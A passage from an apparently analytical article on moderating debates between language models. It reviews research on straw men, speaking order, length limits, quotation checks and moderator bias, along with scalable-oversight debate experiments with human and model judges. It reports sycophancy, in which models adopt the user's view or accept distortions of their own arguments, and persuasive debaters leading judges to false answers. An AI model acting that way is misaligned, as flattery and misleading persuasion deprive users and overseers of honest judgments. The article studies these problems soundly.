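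Omission is harder to correct than distortion because the transcript contains no original argument to check against. Omission is also likely, given how models write about contested questions. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

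When the researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model still produced about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Using debaters from different companies might therefore help, but the views they miss will tend to be the unusual ones.

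One of the debates asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Given only the question, all five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Of the nine human writers, one discussed religious purification and another argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures. When the models were asked for variety, each of these points came from only one of the five. One model also argued that sterility cuts people off from authentic human connection, which none of the human writers suggested.

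Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of the main arguments in the varied essays matched nothing the human writers had argued. A debater that attributed one of these arguments to "critics of the policy" might be creating a hollow man. But each debate had only about five human writers, so an argument missing from their essays could still have supporters elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues also found that people tended to support their arguments with more concrete and specific points than models, which used general, hedged ones. Giving a model a particular writer's main argument, background and tone only partly increased the variety of its supporting points. A model debater may therefore argue for its side's conclusion without giving the reasons that matter most to people who hold that view.

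### What fallacy tests measure

Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, argue that readers can detect a straw man only if they know the correct representation of the view it distorts. Many fallacy tests show readers one comment at a time, so they can't test for this. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of them fallacious. The study did not include straw men. It covered eight other fallacies: appeals to authority, majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, along with false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and slippery slopes.

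In the study, readers rated fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 on average when they thought a person had written them and about 2.5 when they thought an AI had. Whether a comment was labelled as human or AI made little difference to ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People may therefore read openly labelled model debates more critically than forum comments, but they would still need to read the turn that a straw man distorts in order to recognise it.

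Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested straw man arguments in *Truth or Sophistry?*. They asked models factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly and still did not get wrong after seeing the false answer stated without an argument. They then presented up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same fallacy, and repeated the question after each one. After three straw man arguments, Llama 3.1 405B had avoided the wrong answer in 57% of cases, compared with an average of 77% across ten fallacies. The corresponding figures were 78% and 84% for GPT-4, and 85% and 89% for DeepSeek-V3.

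Straw men were more effective than the average fallacy against all three models. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its straw man score by 13 percentage points on one set of questions, the largest gain for any fallacy. The stronger models in the test did better, and all three are several generations old, so current models are probably harder to fool. The arguments could include invented facts, which may have persuaded a model more than the distortion did. Resisting a straw man is also a different skill from pointing one out or avoiding it in one's own writing.

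Models argue differently from people. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) examined replies to attacks on a speaker's character. Human debaters attacked the opponent's character in return 32% of the time, while most of the models did not use this reply. A debate between models may therefore contain fewer personal attacks, but a polite debater can still misstate its opponent's position.

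### Restate, accept, then reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's position so well that the opponent replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." A moderator could require debaters to restate an argument, and have the opponent accept the restatement, before replying to it.

In the speed-limit debate, the debater for the motion writes that injuries will fall by about a fifth even if a third of drivers ignore the signs. Its opponent restates this as "the plan works if drivers obey." The first debater rejects this, pointing to the words "even if". The opponent then writes, "You expect a fall of about a fifth, even with a third of drivers ignoring the limit." Once the first debater accepts this version, the opponent may attack the estimate, the study behind it or the assumption about drivers, but it can no longer claim that the argument depends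 on every driver obeying.

The restatement rule makes debates longer. In a sequential debate with three turns each, five of the six turns reply to an earlier one. The rule adds 10 short messages if every restatement succeeds the first time, and 20 if the opponent rejects each one once. Readers also see each claim at least twice. When the opponent restates a false claim, readers may think both sides accept it unless the opponent marks it as disputed.

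A debater could also abuse its veto. If instructed to win and never concede, it might reject fair restatements to delay the rebuttal or to get a version stronger than what it originally wrote. The moderator would need to limit the number of attempts and settle disputes by checking the restatement against the original text. That brings back the risk of a biased moderator, though comparing two sentences is a narrower task than summarising a whole debate.

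The rule also doesn't stop a debater from choosing a weaker argument to answer. A debater can restate the argument about fuel savings accurately, get its opponent's approval and never mention injuries. To prevent this, each debater could name its most important argument, which the opponent would have to restate and answer first. Views that neither side was assigned would still go unrepresented.

The more worrying failure is that a debater too readily accepts a misstatement of its own argument. Suppose the opponent restates the argument as "a lower limit could make some streets safer, though much depends on how drivers behave." A compliant debater accepts this because it is polite, on topic and not obviously false. But it omits the size of the effect and the claim that the effect persists even when many drivers disobey the limit. The opponent can then argue that the case fails because drivers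 won't behave, which is still a straw man even though the debater approved the restatement.

Stevens explains how people come to accept distorted versions of their own arguments. In one of the paper's examples, set in the early 1970s, a woman leaves her job because of what people would later call sexual harassment. She has no term for it and gives her father a confused account. He describes the problem as annoying colleagues, and she accepts both his description and his conclusion that she had no good reason to leave. People can also be misled about their own arguments when they have forgotten the details.

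A model can reread its earlier turn, so forgetting should be less of a problem. But a model that can describe its assigned view mainly in general phrases may be unable to correct an opponent's bland restatement of it. If both models tend towards the same hedged version of an argument, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, both may accept that version as accurate.

Models also tend to agree with other people's positions. Three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested on public policy largely followed whatever view the user expressed. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, link models' apparent political leanings to the same tendency to adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Instructing a debater to defend its side should partly counteract this by giving it a reason to object.

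An accepted restatement may also influence later turns. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked models 30 divisive questions, with and without a few arguments for one side. When asked directly whether it agreed, gpt-oss-120b took that side on 1 question without the arguments, 12 when the prompt listed them, and 17 when the prompt also recorded the model as having agreed with each. With yes-or-no answers, however, the plain list had the larger effect.

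None of the research covered here tests the restate-and-accept rule between two models. Organisers could test it by mixing fair restatements with altered ones that leave out a number or a condition, then comparing the share of each that debaters accept. If a debater accepts nine in ten of the fair ones and eight in ten of the altered ones, its approval is very weak evidence that a restatement is fair.

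## What the moderator's rules change

Besides requiring fair restatements, a moderator can decide who speaks first, how long each turn may be, which claims need a source and when the debate ends. Researchers have tested some of these rules, but usually by counting right answers or wins. Hardly anyone has measured whether a rule makes arguments better sourced. Many of the tests also used groups of models that sought the right answer together and could change their minds, which debaters with assigned sides can't do.

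### Who speaks first

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can attack the first speaker's latest argument and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues tested whether this matters. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a model judged the debates. Six pairings of models each held 290 sequential debates, and in five of those pairings the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

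Speaking last may not explain all of the second speaker's advantage. In each sequential debate, one model chose its side, often to suit a fictional judge described in its instructions. The actual judge tended to favour the same answer whichever models were debating. If the model that chose its side also tended to speak first, the second speaker would often have had the answer the judge preferred regardless of speaking order.

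Human judges leaned towards the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. The first speaker won 63% of the verdicts when accusing the real culprit and 59% when accusing the wrong suspect, which left 41% of the judges with the right answer in the second case. Speaking first therefore seems to have helped whether or not the speaker was right. But the researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each one. If the first speaker's suspect happened to look guiltier in two or three of them, that alone could produce the result.

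Speaking first also helped in groups of models with no assigned sides. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two weaker ones, had them answer multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, and took a majority vote. When the stronger model and the weaker ones started from different answers and the group settled on one of them, the stronger model's answer prevailed 80% of the time if it spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The first speaker gained here by winning the others over, which can't happen when the other debater has to keep its side.

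Speaking order can evidently affect a verdict, but nobody can yet predict which speaker a given audience will favour. Organisers can hold each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the work and may produce two different winners. They can also use the simultaneous format, which gives neither side an extra reply, but every rebuttal then arrives a round late and nobody can answer final-round claims.

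### Length limits

Models write a lot when no rule limits their length. In a competition for debating systems with retrieval, *DS@GT at Touché* (2025) found its models notably wordier than the competition's baseline system. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, shorter and slower messages removed a model's advantage over elite human debaters, partly because they contained fewer claims.

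Debates can be cut by about half without changing how often the judge is right. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one debater argued for the correct answer to an exam question and another for a wrong one. A third model, called the moderator, asked questions and then judged the debate by picking an answer. The researchers measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

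| | Length with the smaller judge | Judge's accuracy | Length with the larger judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1,531 tokens | 52.0% | 1,617 tokens | 64.7% |
| Instruction to be concise | 829 | 52.3% | 847 | 65.7% |
| Judge may interrupt, no training | 1,690 | 53.7% | 1,707 | 65.3% |
| Judge may interrupt, after training | 782 | 58.3% | 806 | 65.7% |

Giving an untrained judge the power to cut debaters off made the debates longer. Untrained models generally interrupted before they had heard enough, which often led to extra rounds. Training fixed this, but the trained judge shortened the debates only slightly more than a plain request to be brief did. The experiment doesn't show what the debaters left out, which may have been padding or the details a reader would need to check a claim.

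Equal limits might also stop a debater from winning by writing more. In the detective-story debates, making one side's case longer, with one extra supporting reason, shifted human verdicts towards that side by 11 percentage points, but the uncertainty range was from just below zero to 22. The evidence is firmer for the study's four persuasive styles combined (length, jargon, logical fallacies and early anchoring on a favourable point), which shifted verdicts by 8.6 points on average. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary wordiness may matter less.

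Length limits are practical because a program can enforce them. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, told models to write exactly five sentences in most turns, each under 50 words, and in one set of debates they kept to the sentence count at least 90% of the time. People on the debating site DebateArt work under similar limits. According to *Debatrix* (2024), whoever starts a debate there sets the maximum number of characters, the number of rounds (up to five), and a deadline of between 12 hours and two weeks for each turn. A debater who misses the deadline forfeits the round. The instructions for *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) also included a 100-word limit, but the researchers chose not to enforce it.

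Word limits can also make the text denser, as happened in the persuasion experiments. A debater limited to 200 words may keep its figures and cut the qualification that makes them true. Also limiting the number of factual claims per turn is a plausible way to address this more directly.

### A source for each claim

A rule that every factual claim needs a source will raise the citation rate almost automatically, but it won't improve citation support unless someone checks the sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters must give a web address whenever they highlight evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses an automatic check. Its debaters argue about a story that the judge has not read, and they mark each quotation from it. A program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.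 In later rounds, everyone sees the quotation labelled as verified or unverified.

The judge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also sees these labels and is told not to trust unverified quotations. Words that a debater just puts in quotation marks count as unverified.

This check is easy to run and catches invented wording, but a misleading quote can still pass if its wording is accurate. If a report states that "there is no evidence that injuries fell", a debater could quote only "injuries fell". DeepDebater's use of the Senate testimony on North American cooperation would also have passed, because the system quoted the witness correctly and made its error in the summary. If the program that runs the check deletes all punctuation, it will treat 2.3% and 23% as a match, because both become 23.

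The check is also easier to run on one story than on the open web, where the page may be behind a paywall. None of the research covered here tests whether a quotation rule improves sourcing in debates that draw on the web.

Attention to evidence may help human judges. In the detective-story study, 242 people explained their verdicts. Those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that a moderator could improve verdicts by directing attention to sources, because careful readers may be more likely both to mention evidence and to get the answer right.

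A strict source rule would exclude first-hand knowledge such as the bus driver's. With models, the more likely side effect is that they add more citations after writing the claim. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* tells debaters to keep adding quotations, which gives the opponent more to check in the same amount of time.

### New arguments and repetition

Lai's study is the best test so far of a rule against repetition. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, held eight-turn debates in six languages on 71 motions from the world universities debating championship. A program split each turn into separate arguments and scored how similar each one was to the closest earlier argument in the same debate. A score close to 1 means the two have nearly the same meaning, even in different words.

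Lai then repeated the debates with an extra instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or trade-off in every turn. On the main measure, similarity fell by 0.022 in English and 0.020 in Chinese. A stronger novelty instruction, tested on ten motions in those two languages, lowered it by 0.029 and 0.027. A second similarity measure showed reductions of 0.023 and 0.035.

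All of these are small, under 0.04. Under the ordinary instructions, Chinese debates scored 0.047 higher than English ones, and most of that gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English. How similarity is measured can therefore matter more than the moderator's instruction.

The debates did not clearly get better either. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated them for engagement and the quality of the final arguments, and the milder instruction raised those ratings significantly only in English. No people rated the debates, but human annotators checked the similarity scores by labelling 200 pairs of arguments as repetitive or not. Their labels matched the main score only weakly (a correlation of 0.195).

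The mismatch arises partly because a rebuttal resembles the claim it rebuts. "Lower limits reduce injuries" and "lower limits have not reduced injuries here" score as similar on this kind of measure, but a debate needs replies like the second. A moderator that struck out turns for high similarity would remove good rebuttals along with the repetition.

Lai's instruction to make new arguments applied to every turn, including closings, so a debater that obeyed it would end with material that its opponent had little or no chance to answer. The detective-story debates instead allowed new interpretations in the rebuttals but no new evidence. Requiring new arguments in every turn may also push a debater towards weaker claims once it runs out of good evidence.

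### A duty to answer the main point

Human debating has long had a rule of this kind. In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the 32 tournament debates in *DebateBench* (2025), the last two speakers must identify the major clashes and explain why their team won. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* has a looser rule for its models. A debater may concede, challenge or ignore an objection, but an opponent can keep raising an important one that hasn't been answered.

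Lai's ten-motion test included a "targeted clash" instruction, which lowered similarity on the main measure in both languages. Models told to clash therefore didn't just repeat the same material. But the score doesn't measure whether a reply addressed the opponent's point, and nobody rated these debates for quality. The rule is plausible for model debaters, though no direct evidence supports it.

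Someone also has to decide what the main point is. If the moderator decides, it gains a lot of influence over the debate. If each debater names its own, a clever one will choose whatever is hardest to attack, perhaps a value judgment with no facts to check. Letting the debaters choose still seems better, because readers can see the choice and criticise it.

### How hard the debaters should fight

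In *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024), a human moderator sets the topic and a "contentiousness" level, a number for the degree of conflict that starts at 0.9. The system divides this number by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals. The debaters move on to closing remarks once it drops below 0.1 or a model's score for argument quality falls. If the score never falls, the debate runs for 12 rounds.

Chang illustrates the levels with GPT-4's answers about gene editing. At 0.9, the model wrote that it "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5 it gave the benefits and the risks equal weight, and at 0 it welcomed a "groundbreaking advance". The setting therefore changes the model's position as well as its tone. This suits Chang, who wanted the debate to end with a proposal both models could support. But in a debate with assigned sides, the model assigned to oppose gene editing would have stopped opposing it about halfway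 down the scale.

Chang also argued that two models are extremely unlikely to agree on a false premise, which was optimistic given how often models share errors. If the moderator made the debate less contentious, the models would raise even fewer objections to a mistake they share.

Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect on questions with right and wrong answers. They told models to be more or less agreeable in groups where one stronger model spoke after two weaker ones. Making the stronger model less agreeable raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points, and making it more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Making the weaker models less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Being less agreeable therefore helped when the more accurate model did it, but a moderator usually doesn't know which debater is more accurate. A reasonable compromise is to let debaters concede a particular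 fact but not their side, though nobody has tested this in a moderated debate.

### When to stop

In most tests, short debates worked at least as well as longer ones. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback on questions about cultural norms. They were most accurate after a single round, at 79.7%, and in longer debates one of them sometimes stopped advancing the discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that accuracy fell slightly as models talked for longer before voting. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth, and a short fixed limit did as well as stopping rules based on the models' answers, with less computation.

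Longer discussion can also produce false agreement. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), models debated whether documents were relevant to a search. They kept 96% of their first-round agreements in the second round. After that, they increasingly agreed, wrongly, that the documents in the remaining unclear cases were irrelevant. In *WISE* (2025), however, accuracy on puzzles that combined text and images rose with every round, because models could correct their earlier mistakes.

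All these groups were free to agree, and much of the harm came from agreeing too easily. Debaters with assigned sides shouldn't have that problem, so extra rounds may hurt them less. They also need a third round to argue about sources. If one debater cites a report in the first round and its opponent challenges the citation in the second, the first debater can't defend it until the third.

Rules that stop a debate when the models agree don't transfer well to debates where the models are supposed to defend opposing sides. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model scores how closely the positions match after each round, and the score is used to decide when to stop. If both debaters kept defending their sides, their positions would never match, so a high score would mean one of them had given in.

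*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains one model to decide both when a debate should stop and which answer is right, so the moderator is also the judge. With debaters using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this system answered 67.2% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. Accuracy was 63.6% when the trained model judged debates fixed at three rounds, and about 62% when it chose the stopping point but something else picked the answer. A stopping rule that works with one judge may therefore not work with another.

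### How often to step in

Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) compared general approaches to moderation in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*. They ran 720 simulated discussions in which six open-weight models played all the participants, including some trolls, and the facilitator, their term for a moderator who takes part in the conversation. A quarter of the discussions had no facilitator. In the rest, the facilitator was given either a basic instruction to keep things civil, a version of an online forum's guidelines for human moderators, or a gentler approach that avoids giving opinions or directions.

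With no facilitator, the participants' comments averaged 0.184 on a hostility scale from 0 to 1. The three approaches lowered this by 0.030, 0.032 and 0.040. Hostility rose gradually in discussions with no facilitator. The gentler approach reversed this trend, while the forum guidelines did not significantly change it. The choice of approach did not significantly affect the next comment by a participant the facilitator had just addressed. Tsirmpas and colleagues conclude that the approach changes the course of the whole discussion rather than one person's behaviour.

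The evidence is stronger for having a facilitator than for choosing one approach over another. The three reductions in hostility differ by no more than 0.010, about one standard error. The researchers did not measure sourcing. Their participants were models instructed to react to provocation, whereas two models in a formal debate are rarely rude in the first place.

Most of the facilitator models commented at nearly every opportunity, although their instructions were to step in only when necessary. These models were fairly small, so the best current ones may intervene less.

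Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* that needless interventions can make human discussions more hostile, while waiting too long lets a dispute escalate. Even experienced human facilitators are not confident that they can spot trouble early. They usually start with a mild step, such as a reminder of the rules, and leave penalties for last. In a debate between models, the simplest solution is to let the moderator speak only after a defined event, such as a broken link or a formal challenge, so that it doesn't have to judge when to intervene.

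### How a moderator can distort a debate

Every rule that needs judgment gives the moderator a chance to favour one side. Any bias may be hard to see, because the transcript shows the moderator's interventions but not the ones it failed to make. Suppose each debater makes ten claims without a source, and the moderator challenges nine of the first debater's claims and six of the second's. Each challenge looks fair, but the first debater keeps one unsupported claim and the second keeps four. The first also looks more careless because the moderator corrected it more often.

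The risk is probably greater when the moderator and one debater run on the same model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that three known biases of model judges also matter in debates. Such judges can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. A moderator that favours its own writing might rate its own model's turns as clearer and ask for fewer sources. Tsirmpas and colleagues could not test for this because their facilitator shared a model with every participant.

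None of the research covered here measures whether a moderator enforces its rules equally on two debaters. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) comes closest. In one of its examples, a model judge and a model critic discussed two answers, and swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't test the enforcement of rules. Organisers could test for equal enforcement by giving the moderator the same transcript twice, with the debaters' names and sides exchanged the second time, and counting the rulings that change.

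A moderator can also slant its summaries or end the debate at a bad moment, such as just after a strong attack, before the other side can answer. An untrained moderator might do this without favouring either side, because it decides it has heard enough, as the untrained judges did in the interruption experiment.

### Rules for the speed-limit debate

A short set of rules for the motion on 30 km/h limits could look like this.

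| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold the debate twice, with the speaking order reversed | Measured order effects, with model judges and with people |
| 2. At most 200 words and five factual claims a turn | Word limit: tests with model judges. Claim limit: only plausible |
| 3. Give each factual claim a link and an exact quotation, with the sentences before and after it | Matching catches invented wording. Effect on sourcing: only plausible |
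| 4. Name your main point, and answer your opponent's first | Human tournament practice. For models, only plausible |
| 5. No new evidence in the last turn, and no repetition except to answer an objection | Novelty instructions had small effects on models. The ban on late evidence is only plausible |
| 6. You may concede a fact but not your side | Only plausible |
| 7. Three rounds, with no early finish | Indirect and mixed: groups of models looking for a right answer |
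| 8. The moderator speaks only after a failed check or a challenge, and quotes instead of summarising | Indirect: simulated facilitators intervened constantly |
| 9. The moderator runs on a model that neither debater uses | Indirect: known biases of model judges |

In the first round, the debater against the motion claims that the lower limit delays buses by four minutes. It links to a bus company's report and quotes the sentence "Journey times on route 12 rose by four minutes after the change." A program opens the link and finds the sentence, so the quotation counts as verified and the moderator stays silent.

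Rule 3 also puts the next sentence of the report into the transcript: "Roadworks closed one lane for most of this period." In the second round, the debater for the motion files a challenge, arguing that the roadworks could have caused the delay. The moderator quotes both sentences and asks the other debater to defend the claim, narrow it or withdraw it.

The debater narrows its claim of four minutes. It quotes a line from the same report showing that two routes with no roadworks slowed by one minute. Because this is still the second round, new evidence is allowed and the other side has a turn left to answer it. The moderator checks the quotation and records that a claim of one minute on two routes has replaced the claim of four minutes. If the debater goes back to four minutes in its closing turn, the moderator strikes the figure out and links to this ruling.

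A poor moderator could spoil this exchange in several ways. If it wrote that the challenge had "refuted the claim about buses", readers would wrongly dismiss the one-minute delay, which the report supports. If it ended the debate right after the challenge, the challenged debater could not narrow its claim. It might also accept the other side's quotation from the hospital study without the sentences around it, so that only one debater had to defend its source.

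The rules also rely on the opponent to read the sources. If the report had mentioned the roadworks 20 pages after the quoted passage, the sentences around the quotation would have looked harmless. The four-minute figure would then have gone unchallenged, with a working link and a verified quotation, unless the opponent read that far. The moderator could open one citation from each turn at random and read the whole source. If one of five citations in a turn were misleading, the moderator would pick it a fifth of the time.

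## Whether a debate helps its judge reach the right answer

The judge may pick the wrong side even if a moderator has every quotation checked and every claim narrowed. Much of the research on debate is about judges, because Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually measure accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer.

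Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with a known answer. They could check a verdict on whether injuries fell during a city's trial of a lower speed limit, but not a verdict on whether the city should lower the limit, because that answer depends partly on what people value. The results in this section therefore apply more to the factual disputes within a debate than to its motion.

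### The standard experiment

One copy of a strong model defends the true answer to a question and another copy defends a false one. The judge is a person or a weaker model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but some judges already know the answer, so researchers also measure judges' accuracy without help.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. They assign the consultant the true answer half the time, so a judge who always or never believed it would score 50%. To do better, the judge has to work out when the consultant is defending a false answer, with no opponent to point it out. Consultancy is a harsher test than asking an ordinary chatbot, which isn't instructed to defend a false answer half the time.

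*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports the best-known results, which come from the debates described earlier about a story the judge had not read. Both arrangements limited transcripts to 900 words, so debates could not do better just by supplying more text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

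The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several replies and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the same kind of selection lowered the accuracy of a lone model's claims. Persuasive skill may therefore help the judge when the model faces an opponent, at least when both sides can quote from the same text. However, the experiment did not measure how many of the debaters' claims were true.

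### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

Other early experiments, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), suggest that the hidden story was essential. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

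Without such a text, the advantage shrank or disappeared. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered the question directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

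A debater who can read a text hidden from the judge can pass on information from it. Even the debater with the false answer has to quote real passages to look credible, and those passages show the judge more of the text. Debaters with retrieval similarly read pages that the judge has not opened, which is a reason to expect their debate to help the judge more than one in which both models write from memory.

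However, both debaters have the whole story, and its text settles every question about the plot, so a verified quotation from it is good evidence. Debaters who search the web don't have all the relevant pages, and the pages they find don't settle every question. For example, verifying a quotation from a bus company's report shows only that the company wrote it.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

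People are rarely as neutral about a public controversy as they are about an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions between rounds. The experiment included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

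| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The researchers emphasise a larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, which is the gap between their final scores under debate and under consultancy. About half of that gap arose because their scores fell under consultancy. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

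Having an opponent in the debate seems to have helped mostly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. When a consultant argued for the false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, the judge switched about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but 8.6% of debates. Debaters also relied on conflicting evidence more often than consultants did, according to two models that classified their arguments.

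The judges' confidence was also more informative after debates than after consultancy, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have done better to state 50% every time.

The way the researchers chose the judges weakens the comparison. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group and already had some practice. Accuracy at the start of the two sets of sessions was within two points, but careful people may still learn more from an exchange than others who start at the same level.

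The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with models as judges, so the results provide no evidence about people. The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret because about four in five of the claims were true, and a judge that always answered "true" would score around 80%. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o matched the human judges at 69.8% and reached 78.5% when it took on a participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew about them.

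### People and models as judges of the same questions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, two of which involved group discussion. In each condition, about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

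Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain, when people read a debate and then answered the same question again. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when people questioned a consultant. In a third condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the second score was not significantly better than chance.

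The main result is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate condition, so the gain is about 15 more right answers. That group also started below 50% accuracy. If they had all been guessing both times, their accuracy would have risen to about 50% without any help from the debate. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

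Accuracy rose in both group conditions, whose members read the debates alone before discussing them, which makes the finding more believable. When the researchers combined one of these conditions with the main debate condition, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts.

Models gave mixed results as judges.

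| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Significant gain |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | Not significant |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | Not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | Just short of significant (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Significant fall |

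Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Persuasive arguments in general, rather than debate specifically, may therefore make it less accurate.

Unlike the people, most of these models already knew most of the answers. They therefore had little to learn from a debate and many opportunities to be misled by it, and the researchers give the same explanation. Part of the difference between people and models thus comes from what they knew beforehand.

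To give the models something to correct, the researchers ran more debates in which half the judges were told to hold a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because a model may keep a false belief only because it was told to. The researchers acknowledge this, and that no outside experts had checked the answers they treated as true.

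The debaters in this experiment had no documents that the judges couldn't see, so the experiment can show that arguments from a stronger model help people a little on unfamiliar questions, but it can't show whether judges reward good sources.

### Groups of judges

Combining people's verdicts worked better than having them talk. The researchers grouped the individual answers and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. Both gains were significant, though they come from reanalyzing the same verdicts.

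Discussing the debate did not measurably improve participants' accuracy. Those who met in small groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over for three to ten minutes. When a person discussed it with two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Discussion among models sometimes made their verdicts less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels that did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it (25.8% against 17.7%). In panels of different models, by contrast, judges with the wrong answer were more likely to change than those with the right one.

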